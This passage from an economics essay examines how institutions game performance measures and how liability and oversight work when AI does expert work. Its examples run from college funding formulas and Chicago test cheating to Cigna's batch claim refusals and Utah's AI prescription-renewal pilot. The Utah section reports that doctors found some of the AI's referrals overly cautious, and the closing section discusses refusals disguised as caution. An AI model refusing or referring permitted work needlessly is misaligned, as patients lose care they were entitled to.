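But colleges did respond to the formulas. Suppose a state pays $2,000 for each two-year degree and $1,000 for each short certificate. A college that can teach 6,000 credits can earn $200,000 by awarding 100 degrees of 60 credits, or $400,000 by awarding 400 certificates of 15 credits. Nicholas Hillman and colleagues found in 2015 that community colleges in Washington State awarded more short certificates after the state adopted performance funding, but generally no more two-year degrees.

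Colleges can also admit students who are more likely to graduate. After Indiana tied funding to degrees, its public universities accepted a smaller share of applicants but didn't produce more graduates, according to a 2017 study by Mark Umbricht and colleagues. This is case selection, as with the heart surgeons. Some states now pay extra for graduates from poor families, which is a simple form of risk adjustment.

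AI gives these formulas another weakness. If a state pays $5,000 per graduate, a college loses money when it expels a student for handing in work done by AI, and gains money if it sets only assignments that AI can do. The state would need outside exams to find out whether the additional graduates had learned anything.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Outside exams are reliable only if the people with a stake in the scores can't change the answers. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Staff at schools that didn't improve could lose their jobs. But teachers gave the tests to their own pupils, and some changed wrong answers to right ones afterwards.

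Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt worked out how to detect teachers who cheat on their pupils' tests in *Rotten Apples* (2003), using Chicago test results from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next. Scores also jump under a good teacher, but the pupils should keep most of what they learned. They also looked for odd patterns of answers. A teacher in a hurry might fill in the same block of answers on many sheets, so that 15 pupils agree on six hard questions in a row but on little else. Pupils might also get the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong.

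Either sign can have an innocent cause. Pupils may have a bad day when they take the next year's test, or give the same answers because their teacher covered one topic especially well. But both causes would rarely affect the same class. Suppose 50 of 1,000 classes have a suspicious jump in scores and 50 have suspicious answers. If the two signs were unrelated, only two or three classes would have both. If 30 have both, someone probably cheated in most of them.

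Jacob and Levitt found far more overlap than chance would produce. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classes each year. The true rate could be higher, because the method can't detect a teacher who only gives pupils extra time. In 2002 Chicago let Jacob and Levitt choose more than 100 classes for a second, closely supervised test. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes but held up in classes chosen at random or for their good teaching, which is strong evidence that the method works.

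Rewarding teachers for test scores sometimes works, although cheating at this rate is serious. In a randomized trial in rural India, where outsiders ran the tests, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman found that bonuses raised scores in maths and language after two years. Pupils also did better in science and social studies, which earned their teachers no bonus, so the rewarded and unrewarded teaching apparently reinforced each other. In Nashville, however, bonuses of up to $15,000 for maths teachers had no overall effect on scores.

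### The jobs Corinthian paid for

Vocational colleges in the United States often have to show their accreditors that enough graduates find work. Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit chain with more than 70,000 students, paid some employers to hire its graduates. In 2013 HuffPost reported that the chain's campus in Decatur, Georgia, had paid employers $2,000 for each graduate they hired for at least 30 days. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, sued the company in 2014, alleging that it also counted jobs that lasted a single day if the employer promised a second day.

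Suppose an accreditor requires 70 per cent of graduates to find jobs, and only 60 of a programme's 100 graduates have done so. The college could pay for ten more jobs at $2,000 each, spending $20,000 to keep a programme that brings in perhaps $1.5 million a year in tuition. The payments would help the graduates only briefly, and the job figures would mislead applicants deciding whether to borrow for the course.

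In April 2015 the Department of Education fined Corinthian $30 million for false placement rates at its Heald colleges, and the chain closed its remaining campuses the same month. In 2022 the government cancelled $5.8 billion in loans for 560,000 of Corinthian's former students.

### The federal earnings test

In 2025 Congress passed a new test that judges college programmes by their graduates' earnings, a measure that is harder to fake. Undergraduate programmes must show that their graduates earn more than people who only finished high school, and graduate programmes must show that theirs earn more than people with only a bachelor's degree. The final rule, set out in the U.S. Department of Education's *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (2026), applies to every programme that qualifies for federal student aid. According to NASFAA's *ED Publishes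 Final Regulations Implementing OBBBA Accountability Framework*, most of the rule takes effect in July 2027, but colleges could adopt it from July 2026.

For an undergraduate programme, the government compares its graduates' median earnings four years after graduation with the median for workers aged 25 to 34 who have only a high school diploma, usually in the same state. It counts only graduates who received federal aid, have a job and are no longer studying.

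A programme that fails in two of three consecutive years loses access to federal Direct Loans, but its students can usually still get Pell Grants. Under the version the U.S. Department of Education negotiated in January, failing programmes would also lose Pell Grants if they accounted for at least half of the college's aid recipients or aid money. The final rule gives colleges more ways to avoid losing Pell Grants, according to CAPPS's *Department of Education’s Final Earnings Accountability Rule for Higher Ed Institutions*. IHEP's *How ED’s Final Accountability and Transparency Rule Will Help Students* objects that the penalty is too weak, since failing career programmes lost all federal aid under a 2023 rule.

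The new test replaces one that compared graduates' debts with their earnings. The Department argued that the old test mostly identified the same failing programmes. But the new test doesn't measure price, so a college can't pass by charging less, and a $60,000 course gets the same result as a $6,000 one if their graduates earn the same.

Earnings are harder to fake than placement rates because the figures come from federal records rather than from the college. To inflate them, a college would have to find its graduates four years later and persuade their employers to report false wages. The cost alone might not deter a college. If a programme needed 11 more graduates above the threshold, and each was $3,000 short, topping up their pay would cost about $33,000 a year, not much more than Corinthian's method.

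Changing which students the college admits would be easier and legal. Suppose a certificate programme takes two kinds of student. Experienced workers would earn $42,000 without the certificate and $45,000 with it. Newcomers to the field would earn $24,000 without it and $33,000 with it. The table shows the results for 100 graduates if the threshold is $36,000.

| | 40 experienced, 60 newcomers | 60 experienced, 40 newcomers |
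|---|---|---|
| Median earnings | $33,000 | $45,000 |
| Result | Fails | Passes |
| Average gain from the certificate | $6,600 | $5,400 |

The college passes the test by turning away the students it would help most. It could also let weaker students drop out, because the test counts only those who finish. A fairer test would compare graduates with similar people who didn't take the course, but that requires good data on what students earned before they enrolled, and many enroll at 18, with little earnings history.

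The four-year delay also makes the measure noisier as AI changes the job market. A student who finished a bookkeeping course in 2024 will have his earnings measured in 2028. If AI has cut bookkeepers' pay by then, the programme may fail the test even though it was a sensible choice when he enrolled. That result would still be a useful warning to new students about pay, but it would be weak evidence about the quality of the teaching.

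Tax records are unreliable where workers don't report all their tips, and the rule won't apply to programmes leading to tipped jobs until July 2028, according to McGuireWoods, a law firm. Congress also still uses placement rates. The same law extends Pell Grants to job training of 8 to 15 weeks if 70 per cent of students finish and 70 per cent find jobs (LaFosse, 2025, *CAI Policy Insights*). These programmes must also meet an earnings requirement, which should limit the damage, but a college just short of 70 per cent placement has the same reason to pay employers as Corinthian did.

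### Twice as many papers

Theoretical computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and a paper at STOC, one of the two leading ones, helps a lot in a job application. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. In November, its public list of submissions for the 2027 conference had 1,665 entries.

The organisers blame AI, which they say has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. STOC's explanation of its new rules cites similar growth elsewhere. Submissions rose by 50 per cent at SODA and 66 per cent at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. ICLR adds that much of the recent growth in its field comes from papers with no author qualified to review other people's work, though few conferences have published data on this.

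Some of the extra papers are real advances, because AI can now prove difficult theorems. But a hiring committee that counts papers now learns less about how well candidates understand their own proofs and whether the results matter. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, argues that someone who had spent months on a proof usually knew better than anyone where it was weak. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, adds that a difficult proof used to be a rough sign that the result mattered.

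STOC's 99-member programme committee has about 17 submissions per member; 800 submissions would have meant about 8 each. For 2027, STOC limited each author to five submissions, made the papers public and ended anonymous submission. The cap restrains prolific authors but wouldn't limit the total from a thousand newcomers with one paper each. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) warns that the cap could also hurt students whose supervisor has already reached the limit.

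STOC lets authors use AI but requires them to disclose substantial use. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, notes that authors have no reason to lie if disclosure doesn't affect acceptance, but wonders why STOC wants it in that case. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects that once departments use disclosures to judge people, authors will word them carefully or even misleadingly, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

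### Testing whether authors understand their work

STOC's most unusual rule requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the paper. Authors may use AI to help prepare the slides, but one of them has to appear and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Papers without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn, so the final number of submissions may be lower than 1,665.

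The video is partly a new measure of effort. If each one takes a day to prepare, someone who generated five papers with a few prompts has to spend a working week on the talks. That deters careless submissions whether or not anyone watches the videos, which would take about 700 hours in total. The video is weaker as a test of understanding, because an author can rehearse an explanation written by AI. According to Computational Complexity, reviewers would easily notice an AI script, but the talks could put non-native English speakers at a disadvantage.

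Live questions are a better test because an author who has AI explain the proof until he can answer whatever the committee asks will by then understand it. Preparing for the test produces the understanding it is meant to measure, whereas paying employers or altering answer sheets improves the result without improving the quality being measured. Live questions can therefore restore part of the old signal, provided they are unpredictable and the examiners know the subject.

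An oral exam restores only part of what was lost, because a person can understand a proof without being able to find one or choose a problem worth solving. How much this matters depends on what universities want from researchers. If they mainly want new theorems, they might do better to buy more computing. Braverman reports that some mathematicians think the purpose was always human understanding. If they are right, an oral exam measures something close to the outcome itself.

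Fortnow quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees examine more thoroughly how well candidates understand their own work, perhaps by asking them to explain a proof at the blackboard. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones.

Similar limits are already common in Europe. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, says that every hiring committee she has served on asked for three papers, and that German and Dutch research funders also look at only a few. She argues that applicants then care only about their best three. But applicants can still gain by producing many papers. Suppose each paper has a one in ten chance of being outstanding. A candidate who writes five has less than a 1 per cent chance of having at least three outstanding papers, while one who generates 30 has a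 59 per cent chance. The second candidate also needs to learn only the three papers he submits.

The July 2026 cut-off makes sense because earlier papers are better evidence of their authors' ability. But it also favours established researchers, who can show twenty old papers while a new student can show three. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student, asks committees to announce immediately which kinds of work they will reward, so that students can plan.

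Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which came out of a meeting of mathematicians at Harvard in October, recommends giving credit for clear explanations, new questions, shared software and community leadership, and giving less credit for being first to prove something that AI can prove easily. It also suggests that job applicants might submit explanatory videos. Broader credit would reward useful work that committees have neglected, but AI can write explanations and propose questions too, so a committee that merely counted these would soon have the same problem it has with counting papers.

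Live questioning, like an oral exam, takes a lot of time, so it suits hiring better than conferences. A department with four finalists can question each of them for two hours. Questioning authors for half an hour about every STOC submission would take more than 800 hours, even with only one examiner per session. STOC could instead question authors only when it was about to accept their paper, and check a random sample of the other videos to see whether the requirement was keeping out people who didn't understand their own work.

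## Liability and oversight when AI does the work

When expert work harms someone, a court can judge the expert's effort or the result, much as a buyer can base a fee on either. Under negligence law, the court judges effort, so an expert who took reasonable care owes nothing, however bad the outcome. Under strict liability, it judges the result, and whoever caused the harm must pay for it even if they were careful.

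Professionals are mostly liable only for negligence. If a program does the work and the expert only checks it, a court has to decide how much checking was enough and whether the expert really did it.

### The Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner should have kept someone on board. The barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was away. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Skipping the precaution is negligent if

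B < P × L

Suppose a lawyer would need five hours, at $400 an hour, to reread a long contract for clauses that contradict each other. One such contract in 200 contains a contradiction that will cost the client $100,000, so the expected loss is $500. The lawyer isn't negligent if he skips a $2,000 check that would prevent an expected loss of $500. Now suppose an AI tool finds 80 per cent of contradictions for $20, including the lawyer's time to read its results.

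| Check | Cost | Expected loss prevented | Negligent to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer rereads the contract, no AI | $2,000 | $500 | No |
| AI check | $20 | $400 | Yes |
| Lawyer rereads it after the AI check | $2,000 | $100 | No |
| AI check with 30 false alarms | $1,220 | $400 | No |

If a check is nearly free, the lawyer has a duty to use it. Using it also weakens the case for rereading by hand, because fewer errors are left to find. The last row includes an assumed six minutes of the lawyer's time for each false alarm, which makes the tool expensive to use even though it is cheap to run.

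Courts rarely have such precise figures, and they have traditionally judged professionals by what others in the field do. But in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand reasoned that a whole trade can be careless. He held tug owners liable for not having working radios, over which the crews would have heard a storm warning, although most tug companies didn't supply them. By the same reasoning, a lawyer who skipped the $20 check couldn't defend the omission by showing that other lawyers skip it too.

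### How much of a risky activity to do

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) identifies a gap in negligence law. A careful driver owes nothing to a pedestrian he hits, so he has no reason to consider pedestrians when deciding whether to drive. Strict liability would make him pay for every accident, so he would drive only when the trip was worth more to him than the harm it might cause. Taxi drivers would raise their fares to cover accidents, and people would take fewer taxis.

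This gap matters more when AI lets people do a task many more times. Suppose a clinic renews 1,000 prescriptions a year and harms one patient. With AI it renews 10,000 at half the error rate and harms five. If the clinic took reasonable care every time, it owes those patients nothing. The extra renewals may still be worthwhile, since running out of drugs also harms patients. But only strict liability makes the clinic pay for the harm its mistakes cause.

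Shavell found that strict liability and negligence work equally well for customers who judge the risk correctly. If a renewal costs $4 and causes an average of $3 in harm even with proper care, a well-informed patient will treat the price as $7. A patient who wrongly thinks it is safe will buy it even if it is worth only $5 to him. Strict liability raises the price to $7, so his mistake no longer matters. Buyers of credence goods often can't judge such risks, which is a good argument for making their sellers strictly liable.

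However, Shavell's model leaves out legal costs and assumes that nobody minds risk. In medicine, it is also often hard to tell whether the treatment or the disease caused the harm. American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon, a condition that would exclude AI advice now that so many people use it.

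### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects jurors' judgment of a doctor's care. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over an abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found and whether the jurors learned its error rate.

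In the brain case, about 56 per cent of jurors sided with the patient when they heard nothing about AI. That share fell to 50 per cent if the AI had missed the bleed along with the radiologist, and rose to nearly 75 per cent if the AI had found it. When both had missed it, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong cut the share siding with the patient from a half to a third.

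Jurors are partly right to judge a radiologist more harshly for ignoring a correct AI warning, since the warning gave the radiologist more reason to look again. But if the AI flags 100 scans and only five show bleeding, dismissing a flag is less careless than it seems once a patient has been harmed. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit may order another scan after every flag, and the insurer will pay for the extra scans.

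In a 2026 follow-up that again used the brain case, Bernstein and colleagues randomly divided nearly 300 mock jurors into two groups, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Nearly 75 per cent held the radiologist liable if he had read the scan once, with the AI's result in front of him, compared with 53 per cent if he had read it first without the AI and then again with it. He missed the bleed either way, so reading the scan twice protected him without helping the patient. A hospital could exploit this by adding a first reading that is only a formality. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether two readings would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem.

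Treatment decisions are different because the AI may recommend something unusual. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the doctor either followed or rejected its advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Americans and extended it to Germany. The table shows participants' ratings of how reasonable the doctor's decision was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

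| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

These results suggest that the law would not punish doctors for following unusual advice from AI, although legal scholars had worried that it would. A doctor who followed such advice did at least as well as one who rejected it and gave the standard dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI. Among Americans, the AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and by 0.42 in 2023, whichever dose the doctor gave.

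Tobia and colleagues expected the incentive to follow AI to strengthen as its use became more common. The smaller effect in 2023 doesn't support that, although the two samples may differ and AI has become much more familiar since. The sample of German doctors matters because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, but it included only 248 doctors. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case.

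### Signing what the AI wrote

*Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026) reports that a doctor who uses an AI scribe remains responsible for errors in the notes he signs, while the software company's contract usually limits its own liability. In one evaluation, 18 per cent of notes that doctors had already reviewed left something out and 11.5 per cent contained something the AI had made up. Most of these errors were minor, but 5.3 per cent of notes had a significant one. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would sign about one such note a day.

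More careful checking would use up the time the scribe saves. An extra minute on each of 20 notes adds 20 minutes a day, more than the 16 that scribes saved in the five-hospital study. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Shryock that after 49 perfect notes nobody will read the fiftieth attentively. His hospital has no technical way to confirm that a doctor has read a note before signing it.

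Health authorities nevertheless rely on clinicians to check AI notes. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of official guidance, found that regulators and hospitals treat the notes as drafts until a clinician reviews them, which shifts the risk onto the clinician. That risk is still hard to measure. In September 2026, *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reported no public malpractice cases involving AI scribes, though there may have been private ones.

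Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that malpractice law may also come to require doctors to ask patients about advice from AI that the doctors didn't choose. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly reported no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil. Asking takes a few seconds, so under the Hand formula even a small risk of harm would justify it.

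Lawyers have a clearer duty to check AI's work. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited cases that ChatGPT had invented and stood by them when the court asked questions. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama judge thought that fines weren't deterring lawyers and removed three from the case, although only one of them had used ChatGPT.

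Looking up a case takes perhaps two minutes, so checking 20 citations costs about $270 at $400 an hour. Opposing lawyers also have a strong reason to look for fake citations, unlike most readers of the report for which Deloitte refunded part of its fee. A court can punish a lawyer for citing an invented case even if it didn't affect the result, because the offence is failing to check. But a careless lawyer may confirm only that a case exists, and not that it supports the argument.

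### Refusing a claim in 1.2 seconds

Insurers often need a doctor's approval to refuse a claim on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, signed off on refusals in batches. Software first compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it. Over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

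That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Reading each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, so Cigna had a strong financial reason not to ask for a proper review.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the software sped up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and didn't deny anyone care, because the review came after treatment. The second point is true, but a patient can still end up with the bill. If the rule was so simple that a doctor's reading added nothing, Cigna could have defended the refusals as automated decisions. Instead, a doctor's signature implied medical judgment that nobody could have exercised in 1.2 seconds. The clinicians who review refusals for WISeR could also start signing them without exercising that judgment.

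### Testing the reviewer

Time spent is the easiest evidence of a review to collect. A record of 1.2 seconds proves that nobody read the file, but a reviewer can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it, so minimum times catch only the laziest reviewers.

The number of errors a reviewer catches is better evidence of careful review. A doctor who overrules the software in 3 per cent of cases, for good reasons, must be reading at least some of them. But a doctor who never overrules it may be careless, or the software may be excellent. Rewarding doctors for overruling the software would encourage needless disagreement.

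When a reviewer rarely overrules software, planted test cases can show whether the reviewer is careless or the software is good. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into X-ray screening to see whether staff notice. An insurer could similarly hide 20 valid claims among 1,000 that its software had marked for refusal. A doctor who approved the refusals in batches without reading them would miss all 20.

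The test also helps to estimate how many real errors the reviewer misses. If a reviewer catches 18 of the 20 planted claims and also finds nine real errors, the software probably made about ten errors and the reviewer missed one. The estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted claims, the reviewer's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones, which is difficult because AI's mistakes often look right. In medicine, someone also has to remove them before they affect a patient. A hospital may prefer not to run the test. If it finds that its doctors catch only 60 per cent of planted errors, a patient's lawyer could use that result to show the hospital knew its reviews were weak. Regulators or insurers may therefore have to require these tests.

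### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union avoids some of these questions by making companies strictly liable for defective software. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. If the maker withholds evidence a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if one is likely but the technology makes it too difficult to prove.

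Even then, a bad result leads to liability only if the product is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. If an AI system misses one tumour in 1,000 scans and good radiologists miss two, a court might decide that the system isn't defective, and the patient with the missed tumour would get no compensation.

The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury and damage to property or personal data. A business that loses €100,000 because AI drafted a contract badly can't claim under it. National law still governs the services of doctors and lawyers, and their liability mostly depends on whether they were negligent.

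A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made negligence claims easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI, and in some cases presumed that a company's carelessness had caused the AI's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Insurers exclude AI

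Any liability rule works better if the responsible company can pay, which often depends on insurance. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, which would apply to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover managers and professionals.

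Insurers can usually cope with large individual claims, but they have more trouble with many claims at once, which could happen if 10,000 firms rely on the same faulty model. A firm whose policy excludes AI has to stop using it, buy special cover or bear the risk itself. Some insurers sell such cover, and Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. If insurers can measure the risk, they will charge companies less for safer results. Otherwise, the exclusions will leave many victims suing companies that can't afford to pay.

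### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The company Doctronic began the pilot in January 2026 with about 190 common drugs. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law don't technically allow such renewals, but that Utah waived its rules and the federal drug regulator signalled it wouldn't intervene. The AI verifies the patient's identity and existing prescription, and asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs. It then recommends a renewal or sends the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

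Human review decreases in three phases under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025. Doctors check prescription renewals before they reach the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and after they reach it for the next 1,000. They then check 5 to 10 per cent each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company would check only 10 per cent of cases.

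In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

Utah published results for the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. For every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They agreed with 69 per cent of the referrals and thought the others were overly cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that for a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome".

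A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and 97 per cent of all recommended renewals were approved by at least one doctor. That figure is too high, because getting a second opinion on only the questioned renewals could only raise the approval rate. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent evaluation. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

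The AI's agreement with doctors doesn't show whether patients stayed healthier. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits. The first phase is also too small to rule out rare dangers. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 78 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous ones in 250. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that Utah had added other companies' pilots anyway.

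It isn't clear who would pay if a prescription renewal harmed someone. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers the AI and would hold it to the same legal standard as a doctor (Fortune, 2026). That standard is normally negligence, so a patient would have to show that a careful doctor would have refused the renewal. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says courts haven't yet worked out whether the company has a doctor's responsibility (Marketplace, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

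### How companies can avoid strict liability

If Doctronic and similar companies were strictly liable, patients wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but the companies could still avoid much of the cost, most simply by having too little money to pay in full for the harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies this as one of two weaknesses of liability. The other is that some companies are never sued.

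Suppose a company's software has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 million of harm, and a $500 test would remove the risk. A rich company runs the test because it saves $1,000 in expected damages. A company with only $100,000 to lose skips the test because it would save only $100. A large firm could exploit this by putting its riskiest software in a small subsidiary. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged less to companies that ran the test. Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires the company to have adequate financial resources but sets no minimum amount of insurance.

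Companies can also disclaim liability in their contracts. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reported in March that Doctronic's terms of service did this, although the agreement with the state preserves patients' legal remedies. The state's later list of improvements to the pilot included a change to the terms to clarify liability. The EU directive bars companies from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to injured people, which matters because most patients would accept a disclaimer without reading it.

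Refusing risky clients, another instance of case selection, is harder to prevent because it can look like caution. Suppose renewing a prescription has a 2 per cent chance of causing a frail patient $10,000 of harm, and leaving him without the drug has a 10 per cent chance of causing the same harm. The renewal is better for him, but a strictly liable company saves $200 in expected damages by refusing it and owes nothing if he then falls ill. Regulators would need to check refusals as well as renewals and make sure that patients who are turned away can see a doctor quickly. Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to report how many requests the AI denies and how often doctors agree.
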